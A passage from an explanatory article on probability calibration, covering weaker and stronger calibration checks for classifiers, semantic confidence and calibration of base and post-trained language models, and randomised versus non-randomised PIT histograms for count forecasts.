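| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The classifier gives a 40% chance of "cat" to the 20 photos in the first and third rows, and eight of them show cats, as predicted. The other probabilities also match how often each class occurs. But the top class has a probability of 40% only in the first two rows, where the classifier is right for seven photos out of 20, or 35%. Cats in the third row, where dog was the top class, had raised the frequency of cats to 40%.

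*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2025) calls confidence calibration the weakest notion of calibration. It is weaker than auto-calibration, but this example shows that it can fail when class-wise calibration holds.

With only two classes, auto-calibration, class-wise calibration and class-wise confidence calibration are the same. Confidence calibration is still strictly weaker, as Resin and colleagues correctly list it. *Classifier Calibration* and Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, mistakenly say that it is equivalent to the others. Suppose a filter gives half of all emails an 80% chance of being spam, and all of that half is spam. It gives the other half a 20% chance, and 40% of those are spam. The top class always has probability 0.8, and it is right for 100%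 of the first half and 60% of the second, which averages to 80%. The filter is therefore confidence calibrated, but both of its spam probabilities are wrong.

### When every weaker check passes

Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a classifier that passes all the weaker checks and still fails auto-calibration. It gives six forecasts, all equally often:

| Class 1: forecast (true frequency) | Class 2: forecast (true frequency) | Class 3: forecast (true frequency) |
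|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.1 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

All six forecasts are wrong, but for each class, the errors cancel across the rows where it gets the same probability. For example, class 1 gets a probability of 0.6 in the last two rows, where its frequencies are 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6. The classifier always gives its top class a probability of 0.6, and its top prediction is right 60% of the time, whichever class it predicts. The top class is also the most common class in every row.

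These errors matter to anyone whose decision depends on several classes at once. Suppose the classes are diseases, and a treatment adds one unit of health for patients with disease 1, removes two for patients with disease 2 and has no effect on patients with disease 3. For a patient with the forecast 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, the doctor calculates an expected benefit of $0.3-2\times0.1=0.1$ and treats. With the true frequencies of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the expected benefit is $0.2-2\times0.2=-0.2$, so the treatment does harm on average, and none of the weaker checks would have detected the error.

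Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. One classifier assigns a probability of 90% to a clear road and 10% to a person. Another also assigns 90% to a clear road, but gives the remaining 10% to an animal. A check of only the top class treats the two forecasts as identical, although the car might need to respond differently because people and animals behave differently.

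Users may also want to add probabilities together. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out that a classifier can have calibrated probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" while their sum is a poor guide to whether the photo shows a cat or a dog. This cannot happen with only three classes, because "cat or dog" is then the same as "not rabbit". With four, it can. Resin and colleagues give an example with these equally common forecasts, to which animal names are added here:

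| Forecast (cat, dog, rabbit, fox) | True frequencies | Forecast of "cat or dog" | True frequency of "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The classifier passes both class-wise checks. But its probability of "cat or dog" varies between 0.4 and 0.6, while the photo shows a cat or a dog half the time whatever that probability is.

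### What each check costs

The stronger conditions generally take more work to check. For a classifier with $k$ classes, an analyst needs:

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| Confidence | One reliability diagram |
| Class-wise | $k$ reliability diagrams |
| Class-wise confidence | $k$ reliability diagrams, or more if there are ties |
| Modal | One confusion matrix |
| Marginal | $k$ average probabilities, compared with $k$ frequencies |

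A confusion matrix counts the cases for each combination of predicted class (rows) and actual class (columns). The classifier is modally calibrated if the largest count in every row is the count of correct predictions. In the example with the constant forecast 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, the "cat" row for 100 photos would contain 40 cats, 50 dogs and 10 rabbits. Dogs outnumber cats in that row, so the classifier is not modally calibrated.

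Extra diagrams also spread the data more thinly. If an analyst has 10,000 test images and the classifier has 1,000 classes, a single confidence diagram uses all 10,000 images. Splitting them by predicted class leaves an average of ten images per diagram, which is too few to fill even ten bins reliably. (Auto-calibration is worse still, because the number of samples needed to test it grows exponentially with the number of classes.)

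As a compromise, Resin and colleagues suggest checking modal, marginal and confidence calibration together. This requires one confusion matrix, one list of averages and one reliability diagram. They think it would suit the vast majority of applications, but acknowledge that it "remains to be implemented and explored in practice".

The combination would catch the constant forecast, which fails the modal and marginal checks, and the 40 photos, which fail the confidence check. But it would miss another example from Vaicenavicius and colleagues, in which a classifier gives two forecasts equally often:

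| Class 1: forecast (true frequency) | Class 2: forecast (true frequency) | Class 3: forecast (true frequency) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.1) |
| 0.4 (0.3) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.0 (0.2) |

The top class has probability 0.6 each time and occurs 60% of the time on average. It is also the most common class in both rows, and the average forecast matches the overall frequencies of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The classifier therefore passes all three checks, even though in the second row it gives class 3 a probability of 0 when class 3 occurs 20% of the time.

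A shortlist of answers can also be less reliable than its probabilities imply. Suppose a doctor lists the fewest diseases whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The list would contain diseases 1 and 3 in the first row and diseases 1 and 2 in the second. In both rows, it would include the patient's actual disease only 80% of the time. *Adaptive Set-Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that none of the commonly used weaker conditions guarantees that such lists are valid.

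Class-wise diagrams would reveal the problem in this example. When there are too many classes to check, an analyst could draw diagrams for the few where a mistake would do the most harm. Kumar and colleagues' measure of class-wise error allows for this by weighting each class by its importance.

### Why confidence calibration became the standard

Machine-learning researchers mostly adopted the reliability-diagram check that takes the least work, largely because of a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues that combined a surprising result with a simple measure and an easy fix.

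In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

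One proposed explanation for overconfidence is that a network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still improve its log score on those images by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by the log score.

Guo and colleagues' main measure, the ECE, reduces each network to one number. They also found that a method called *temperature scaling* corrected most of the problem on most of their datasets. It divides all of the network's scores by the same number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

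$$\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Developers choose $T$ using data that the network did not train on. Values above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Guo and colleagues called confidence calibration "perfect calibration", which may have made it sound stronger than it was. *Classifier Calibration* warns that later authors have not always appreciated how much weaker it is than calibration of the full distribution. *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (2024) describes confidence calibration as the most common notion in recent work and lists 16 papers that use it.

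There are also good reasons for the choice. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that many applications need only one confidence value. For example, a system might answer when its confidence is high and refer the case to a person when it is low. If all mistakes are equally serious, its operator mainly needs to know how often the system is right at each level of confidence. Gupta and Ramdas also accept that the condition suits highly accurate classifiers, where users already trust the top predicted class.

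### What is lost by checking only the top class

Checking only the top class's probability doesn't directly test the other probabilities, which may matter more. Kumar and colleagues describe a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Confidence calibration covers only the 50%, but a doctor deciding on further tests would care most about the 10%.

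Pooling the classes can also hide errors in the probability given to the top class. Gupta and Ramdas tested this with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For predictions with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence was 0.545 and overall accuracy was almost the same. But among these predictions, accuracy was only about 20% when the network predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another.

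Those figures come from a small part of the test set, because the network was at least 90% confident about nearly 92% of the images. Among the confident predictions, the overall gap was about 0.01, but for one class it was about 0.05.

Across four networks, Gupta and Ramdas often found the ECE to be two to three times as high when they calculated it separately for each predicted class as when they pooled the classes. Some of that increase may be noise, since the separate groups are smaller. Still, pooling can hide miscalibration but cannot create it, so the true error for separate classes is at least as large as the true pooled error.

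The choice of check can also change which correction method looks best. Kumar and colleagues cite two papers that compared temperature scaling with *vector scaling*, which adjusts each class's score separately. Temperature scaling had better confidence calibration, but vector scaling did better when calibration was measured for each class. A single temperature cannot raise the probabilities of predictions for one class while lowering those for another at the same confidence, as the example of patients with diseases 1 and 2 would require.

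## Judging answers by their meaning instead of their tokens

The class checks need a fixed list of classes, but open questions don't have one. A language model answers them with a string of tokens, and many strings can give the same answer. Some researchers therefore add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning, then check whether the totals are calibrated.

### The case for judging answers

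Suppose a model gives these probabilities to its possible replies to "What is the capital of France?":

| Reply | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | Paris |
| It's Paris | 0.20 | Paris |
| The capital is Paris | 0.15 | Paris |
| Lyon | 0.15 | Lyon |
| It's Lyon | 0.10 | Lyon |

The total for Paris is 0.75, but no token has that probability. The token "Paris" has probability 0.40 at the start of the reply, 0.67 after "It's" and 1 after "The capital is". Using one of these numbers as the model's confidence in the answer would make the result depend on the phrasing. The probability of the whole reply also depends on the phrasing, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and so tends to shrink as the reply gets longer.

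People who ask for the capital of France usually care only about the city, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally correct. Base models are typically well calibrated token by token, but a model could predict exactly how often people begin with "It's" and still be badly wrong about capitals.

When a prompt is reworded, the total probability of a meaning can also change less than the probabilities of the individual phrases that express it. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a patient record for which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. A model might assign the two phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under a reworded prompt. The more likely phrase changes, but the total stays at 0.60.

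### B-calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, turned this idea into a definition. They start with a function $B$ that sorts every possible reply $z$ to a question $x$ into a class. The probability of class $k$ is the sum over its replies:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z\mid x).$$

If $B$ groups replies by meaning, the classes are answers, and the probability of the leading answer $k^*$ is the model's *semantic confidence*. In the example, it is 0.75. The model is *B-confidence-calibrated* if, writing $y$ for the reference reply,

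$$P\bigl(B_x(y)=k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*)\bigr)=\pi_x(k^*).$$

Among all questions with a semantic confidence of 0.75, the leading answer should be right 75% of the time.

This is confidence calibration with answers as the classes, so it has the same weaknesses. Nakkiran and colleagues also define a full version, auto-calibration of the answer probabilities, but they do not expect models to satisfy it.

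### Why training might produce it

Nobody trains a base model to have calibrated answers. Its training loss is the log score of the text, one token at a time. But the log score of a whole reply splits into two parts:

$$-\ln p(y\mid x) = -\ln \pi_x\bigl(B_x(y)\bigr) - \ln p\bigl(y\mid x, B_x(y)\bigr).$$

The loss has two parts. The first depends on the probability of the answer, and the second on the probability of the wording given that answer. Better answer probabilities therefore reduce the loss even if the model's phrasing stays the same.

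If the model's semantic confidence is 0.7 on a set of questions, but the leading answer is right for only 60% of them, its probabilities can be adjusted to reduce the loss. Multiplying the probability of every reply that gives the leading answer by about 0.64, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1, lowers the confidence to 0.6. The average loss from the answer part falls from 0.696 to 0.673.

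More generally, let the confidence be $c$, the accuracy $a$ and the factor $e^{\tau}$. The average loss changes by

$$\ln(1-c+c\,e^{\tau})-a\tau.$$

At $\tau=0$, the slope of this expression is $c-a$. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small step in one direction reduces the loss. If they are equal, no step reduces it, because the expression is convex. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss.

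To get from there to real models, they need training to find these adjustments. One difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin adjusting before it has named an answer. To reduce the total for Paris from 0.75 to 0.60, the probabilities of the first token have to change like this:

| First token | Old probability | Chance that the reply then gives Paris | New probability |
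|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 1 | 0.32 |
| It's | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| The | 0.15 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Lyon | 0.15 | 0 | 0.24 |

The calculation is simple if the third column is available. The model therefore needs an estimate, at each point in the reply, of how likely it is to end up at its leading answer. (It does not need to have the right answer.)

The steps of the argument have different levels of support:

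| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to the absence of a helpful adjustment | Proved |
| A model that can predict its own answers needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustments | Proved |
| Training can easily learn adjustments that are easy to compute | Conjectured |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Conjectured, with a proof of a weaker version |
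| Base models are therefore calibrated when they can predict their own answers from the question | Conjectured, with experimental support |

The argument applies to models that minimise the log score on text similar to the test questions. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward instead. Nor does it give a reason to expect calibration in *chain-of-thought* replies, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the model may be unable to predict the answer to a hard problem until it has finished the reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues also would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because such questions are unlike ordinary text.

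The same reasoning may explain why many image classifiers are overconfident and base language models are not. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise. Developers of classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate falls. In the training run by Guo and colleagues, accuracy improved while the log score got worse.

### Testing base and post-trained models

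Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments. They used base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The maths problems came from GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought.

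For each question, they sampled 50 replies, grouped them by answer and took the share of the most common answer as the semantic confidence. They then compared this confidence with how often that answer was right, using a smoothed version of the ECE. The result describes the calibration of the most common answer, but a user who gets a single reply may receive a different one, as a quarter of users would in the Paris and Lyon example.

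| Model | Short or one-sentence answers | Chain of thought, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Only base models that answered straight away were reliably calibrated. Their calibration error showed no relation to their accuracy, and most of those with under a billion parameters were also well calibrated.

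Voting causes the underconfidence with chains of thought. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. If 60% of samples reach the right answer and the other 40% give various wrong ones, the vote is right with a confidence of only 0.6.

The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which kind of post-training harms calibration. The first was the base model. The second added supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the log score on example replies. The third then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since only DPO stops using the log score as its training objective, but the comparison covers a single family of models.

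They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small add-ons to five Qwen base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. The model was better calibrated where this was easy to learn. But the hard cases were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in sentences, so the correlation mostly repeats the contrast between reasoning and immediate answers.

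### What post-training does to probabilities

Researchers can measure the effect of post-training on multiple-choice questions without grouping replies by meaning, because each answer is a single letter. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) studied 15 chat models and found that the probability of the chosen letter was consistently miscalibrated.

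The probabilities still contained useful information. For example, a model that gives 0.9 to all its correct answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones is miscalibrated, but its probabilities separate the two perfectly. A common measure of this separation is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. In an earlier version of the study with 14 models, Plaut and colleagues found average AUROCs from 52% for Falcon 7B to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the most accurate model.

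More accurate models had higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), but accuracy had no clear relation to calibration error (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that under current fine-tuning methods, better models will get better at ranking their answers without becoming better calibrated. The evidence for the claim about calibration is weak. With only 14 models, a 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration may well improve somewhat with accuracy.

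The ranking is useful even when the probabilities aren't calibrated. Plaut and colleagues used 20 questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold below which a model should decline to answer. This substantially improved scores when each wrong answer lost one or two points.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, suggest that the overconfidence comes from training on people's preferences. A model trained this way tends to favour the preferred reply by more than people do. If 70% of people prefer one reply, for example, the model might give it a probability of 95%. The same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates probability on one option whether or not it is right. Further fine-tuning on questions with known answers at least partly reversed the problem, reducing the calibration error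 from 14–20% to 2–7%.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning has more complicated effects. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways on the same pool of maths problems:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learned to imitate correct solutions by a stronger model.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model received a reward when its final answer was right.
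- **Distillation:** the model wrote its own solutions, and the stronger model supplied target probabilities for each token.

Their measure of confidence is how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. It is not a probability of being right, so they tested how well it ranks problems and solutions, although they call this calibration. Before the model began to reason, they checked whether confidence predicted which problems it would solve. Afterwards, they checked whether a vote among only the most confident 10% of solutions was more accurate than a vote among all of them:

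| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, confidence measured before the reasoning was worse than guessing, but confidence measured once the reasoning was complete was the most useful of all. Distillation had the reverse effect, and late in the distilled model's solutions, confidence was higher for wrong solutions than for correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning gave the best signal for abandoning bad solutions partway through.

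These figures average over four benchmarks, some of them small. The contrast also holds on the largest, MATH500, where selecting confident solutions raised accuracy from 83.2% to 86.7% after reinforcement learning and lowered it from 89.0% to 85.8% after distillation. But Li and colleagues trained only one starting model, which was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment has no base model for comparison.

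The first three studies all found that training on preferences or rewards tends to make models overconfident, and neither Plaut and colleagues nor Nakkiran and colleagues found that more accurate models reliably avoid this. Li and colleagues agree with Plaut and colleagues that a post-trained model's probabilities can help to pick out correct answers, but they found that this depends on when the probabilities are read. Ranking problems by the reinforcement-learning model's confidence before it starts reasoning would put them in roughly the reverse of the correct order.

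### The cost of estimating confidence from samples

Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible reply, so researchers estimate semantic confidence from samples. This takes a lot of computation, because an experiment with 50 replies to each of 10,000 questions must generate half a million.

It also introduces a bias. Suppose two answers are equally likely and an analyst draws ten replies. An even split happens only 25% of the time, and otherwise one answer leads by chance. The leading answer's share therefore averages 0.62, even though its true probability is 0.5:

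| Replies sampled | Average share of the leading answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.54 |

If a perfectly calibrated model gives two answers with equal probability, the leading answer in a sample is right half the time, whatever its share. With ten replies per question, the analyst would measure an ECE of 0.12 even though the model's true error is zero. This bias almost disappears when one answer dominates. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the leading answer's average share is still 0.90 with ten replies.

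Resin and colleagues describe a forecaster who reports the frequencies in a small random sample and is marginally calibrated but not auto-calibrated. The analyst is in the same position. When an answer gets 70% of the replies in a sample, it will be right only 50% of the time. Picking the leading answer selects the cases in which chance has inflated its share.

The bias makes models look more overconfident than they are. It therefore cannot explain why base models looked well calibrated in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, although it could have hidden some underconfidence.

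In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose splitting the sampled replies in half. The analyst uses one half to choose the leading answer and the other to measure its share. Chance can still decide which answer wins in the first half, but it does not inflate that answer's share in the second. With two equally likely answers, the measured share averages exactly 0.5.

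Splitting the replies biases the estimate downward if the goal is to find the probability of the model's true leading answer. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the analyst uses five replies to select the leading answer and another five to estimate its probability. The less likely answer wins the first half 32% of the time, so the selected answer's share of the second half averages 0.54. Using all ten replies for both steps would give an average of 0.65. However, 0.54 is the right average for judging the answer that the first half selected, because that answer is sometimes the less likely one.

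Splitting also leaves noise in each share. With five replies in the second half, the share can be 0.4 or 0.6 but never 0.5. With two equally likely answers, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of 0.19 from a single split, worse than the 0.12 from using all ten replies twice. Wang and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over ten random splits of 50 replies. Their proof that splitting gives a lower calibration error assumes that the model is overconfident on hard questions.

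They tested the method on five commercial models and three sets of questions: SimpleQA, the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The split-sample calibration errors were:

| Model | SimpleQA | HLE | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
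| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Splitting lowered the error in all 15 cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.02, so nearly all of the measured error remains. In 12 cases, the split-sample error was also lower than the error of the percentages in the models' replies.

The main problem was that the models kept repeating wrong answers. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer to a question made up 84% of its responses on average but was right only 48% of the time. Semantic confidence measures how consistently a model gives an answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all 50 times has a confidence of 1.

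The high calibration errors on HLE partly reflect how hard it is. A model that always puts all its probability on one answer is as overconfident as possible, and its calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy. The five models were right on 5% to 21% of HLE questions, so their calibration errors could be far larger there than on easier questions.

### Who decides which answers are the same

A sceptic could object that semantic calibration measures the grouping of the replies as much as the model. Suppose someone asks when the *Titanic* sank, the reference answer is 15 April 1912, and the model replies as follows:

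| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.5 |
| 15 April 1912 | 0.3 |
| 14 April 1912 | 0.2 |

If the analyst groups replies by exact date, the leading answer is "1912", which has a confidence of 0.5 and does not match the reference. If they group by year, the model is right with a confidence of 1. Comparing replies in pairs does not determine which grouping to use, because "1912" agrees with both dates but the dates contradict each other.

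In the extreme, if an analyst put every possible reply into one class, the model would always be right with a confidence of 1. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless, like the forecaster who always gives the overall frequencies. A claim of semantic calibration therefore means little unless it comes with a description of how the replies were grouped.

Another language model often groups the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to extract short answers from sentences and, for the factual questions, to decide which answers matched. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models they tested.

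There is good evidence that the grouping does not create the main pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues used simple text-matching rules to extract final answers to maths problems, and base models were still calibrated when they answered directly and still underconfident when they used a chain of thought. Post-trained models are also overconfident on multiple-choice tests, which need no grouping. The objection is stronger for small differences between models on open factual questions, where a stricter judge could change the models' ranking.

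Dixon gives a way to limit how much the grouping can matter. He compares an ideal grouping with the one the analyst actually uses, and lets $e$ be the total probability of replies on which they differ, plus any error in calculating the probabilities. If at least a share $m_0$ of the probability falls on replies that express one of the listed answers, and $e$ is smaller than $m_0$, then the answer probabilities differ by at most

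$$\frac{2e}{m_0}$$

in total. With $e=0.03$ and $m_0=0.8$, the limit is 0.075. With $m_0=0.2$ it rises to 0.30, because the analyst discards most of the replies and scales up the rest. An analyst can therefore check whether disputed replies are common enough to affect the result. Collecting more samples is no substitute, since the same mistake in the grouping will recur every time.

Dixon also questions whether adding up probabilities is enough, even when the answers are grouped well. In a controlled experiment, he gave two small OpenAI models evidence about three possible states, for which he could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. He measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is high when probability is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. The entropy of the models' raw probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct ones. After he fitted a correction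 on separate cases, the correlation rose to 0.74.

The total for each meaning also sometimes shifted when the prompt changed. When the prompt was paraphrased, the corrected probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states lowered these figures to 71% and 81%. A calibration result for one prompt may therefore not carry over to another that contains the same information.

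## Whether a calibration check should add random noise

The main objection to the random numbers in the randomised PIT is that two analysts can get different results from the same forecasts and outcomes.

Suppose ten programs all get the same forecast, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for zero, one and two errors. Six turn out to have no errors, three have one and one has two. The outcomes match the forecast perfectly, so a histogram with five bars should have two programs in each. But the check randomly assigns each error-free program to one of the first three bars, and each program with one error to the fourth or fifth. All five bars come out equal only about 5% of the time, so most analysts would see uneven bars, and the pattern would vary between analysts.

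Defenders of adding noise reply that the test is still valid. If the forecasts are right, the randomised PIT is uniform, so a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Analysts can also use any standard test of uniformity. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, although a dishonest analyst could try several seeds and report the most flattering result.

Validity only concerns false alarms, however. The noise can also hide real faults.

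### The non-randomised PIT histogram

Czado, Gneiting and Held's version replaces each random draw with its average. For an observed count $y$ and a point $u$ between 0 and 1, it uses

$$I(u;y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } u\le F(y-1)\\[4pt] \dfrac{u-F(y-1)}{F(y)-F(y-1)} & \text{if } F(y-1)<u<F(y)\\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } u\ge F(y).\end{cases}$$

$I(u;y)$ is the probability that the randomised PIT would be at most $u$, given the count $y$. The analyst averages $I(u;y)$ over all cases to get $\bar I(u)$, and the histogram bar from $a$ to $b$ has height $\bar I(b)-\bar I(a)$.

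In effect, the method divides each case among the bars instead of putting it in one of them. For the program forecast, the shares are:

| Errors observed | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ten programs now add up to exactly two in every bar, and every analyst gets the same histogram.

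### How much the noise costs

The noise matters most when a test has to detect a fault from limited data. Suppose a tester counts how often the randomised PIT is below 0.3. If the program forecast is perfect, each program adds 1 to the count with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has a variance of 0.21. In the non-randomised version, a program adds 0.5 if it has no errors and 0 if it has any. The average contribution is still 0.3, but the variance is only 0.06, so the other 0.15 came from the random numbers.

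Repeating the randomisation and averaging the histograms has a similar effect. If $V_1$ is the variance with one set of random numbers and $V_0$ the variance without any, then with $M$ sets it is

$$V_M=V_0+\frac{V_1-V_0}{M}.$$

With 25 sets, the variance in the example is 0.066, close to the minimum.

Kheifets and Velasco (2018), in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*, proved this formula and measured what the noise costs in *power*, the chance of detecting a wrong model. They used models of the US Federal Reserve's monthly interest-rate decisions, sorted into four ordered categories from large cuts to large rises. In their simulations, each decision depended on the previous one, but the model under test ignored the previous decision. The table gives the share of simulations in which the test rejected this wrong model at the 5% level, across four versions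 of the model:

| Test | 100 months | 200 months |
|---|---|---|
| One set of random numbers | 23–34% | 23–42% |
| Average of 25 sets | 83–91% | 92–99% |
| Non-randomised | 88–93% | 96–99.5% |

The non-randomised test gave a p-value of 0.001 for all four versions on the real decisions from 1990 to 2006. The randomised test, run with a single set of random numbers, gave p-values from 0.17 to 0.50, so an analyst who ran it once would have had no reason to doubt the model.

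These tests looked at pairs of consecutive months, where the fault lay. The gain was smaller when Kheifets and Velasco tested each month separately. The non-randomised version then detected the fault in only 9–13% of the 100-month simulations, compared with 3–5% for the randomised one.

Averaging the p-values from several sets of random numbers, as the Ebola researchers did, makes the result more repeatable, but each test is still just as noisy. Averaging the histograms before testing removes more of the noise.

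The variance of the non-randomised version depends on the forecasts, so the standard tables for tests of uniformity no longer apply. Kheifets and Velasco instead repeatedly simulate new outcomes from the fitted model, refit the model to them and recalculate the test statistic. This is quick for a small regression model but could be very slow for a neural network. An analyst checking finished forecasts against new data can skip the refitting and simulate outcomes from the forecasts.

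### Double PIT calibration

In 2024, Lu Yang proposed the double PIT, another check that needs no random numbers. It uses the plain PIT, $F(Y)$, which is not uniform for counts even when the forecasts are perfect. But an analyst can calculate the distribution $F(Y)$ would have if the forecasts were right and compare it with the observed one.

Suppose half of all programs get the forecast 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and the other half get 0.3, 0.5, 0.2. In both halves, $F(Y)$ is at most 0.7 only for programs without errors. These should make up 60% of the first half and 30% of the second, so $F(Y)$ should be at most 0.7 for 45% of all programs.

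Let $H(u)$ be the share of cases in which $F(Y)$ should be at most $u$, and $K(u)$ the share in which it is. The forecasts are *double PIT calibrated* if

$$H(u)=K(u)\quad\text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The name comes from a second transform, $H$, applied to $F(Y)$. If the forecasts vary enough for $F(Y)$ to have a continuous distribution, the condition holds exactly when $H(F(Y))$ is uniform, so the analyst can check it with an ordinary histogram of $H(F(Y))$.

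Outcomes with a highest possible value, such as ratings from one to five stars, need an extra check because $F(Y)$ is always 1 for the top category. Resin and colleagues advise checking first whether the top category occurs as often as predicted, and then whether the remaining values are uniform over their part of the scale. The first check is essential because, in one of their examples, the remaining values are uniform even though the lower of two categories occurs twice as often as every forecast implies.

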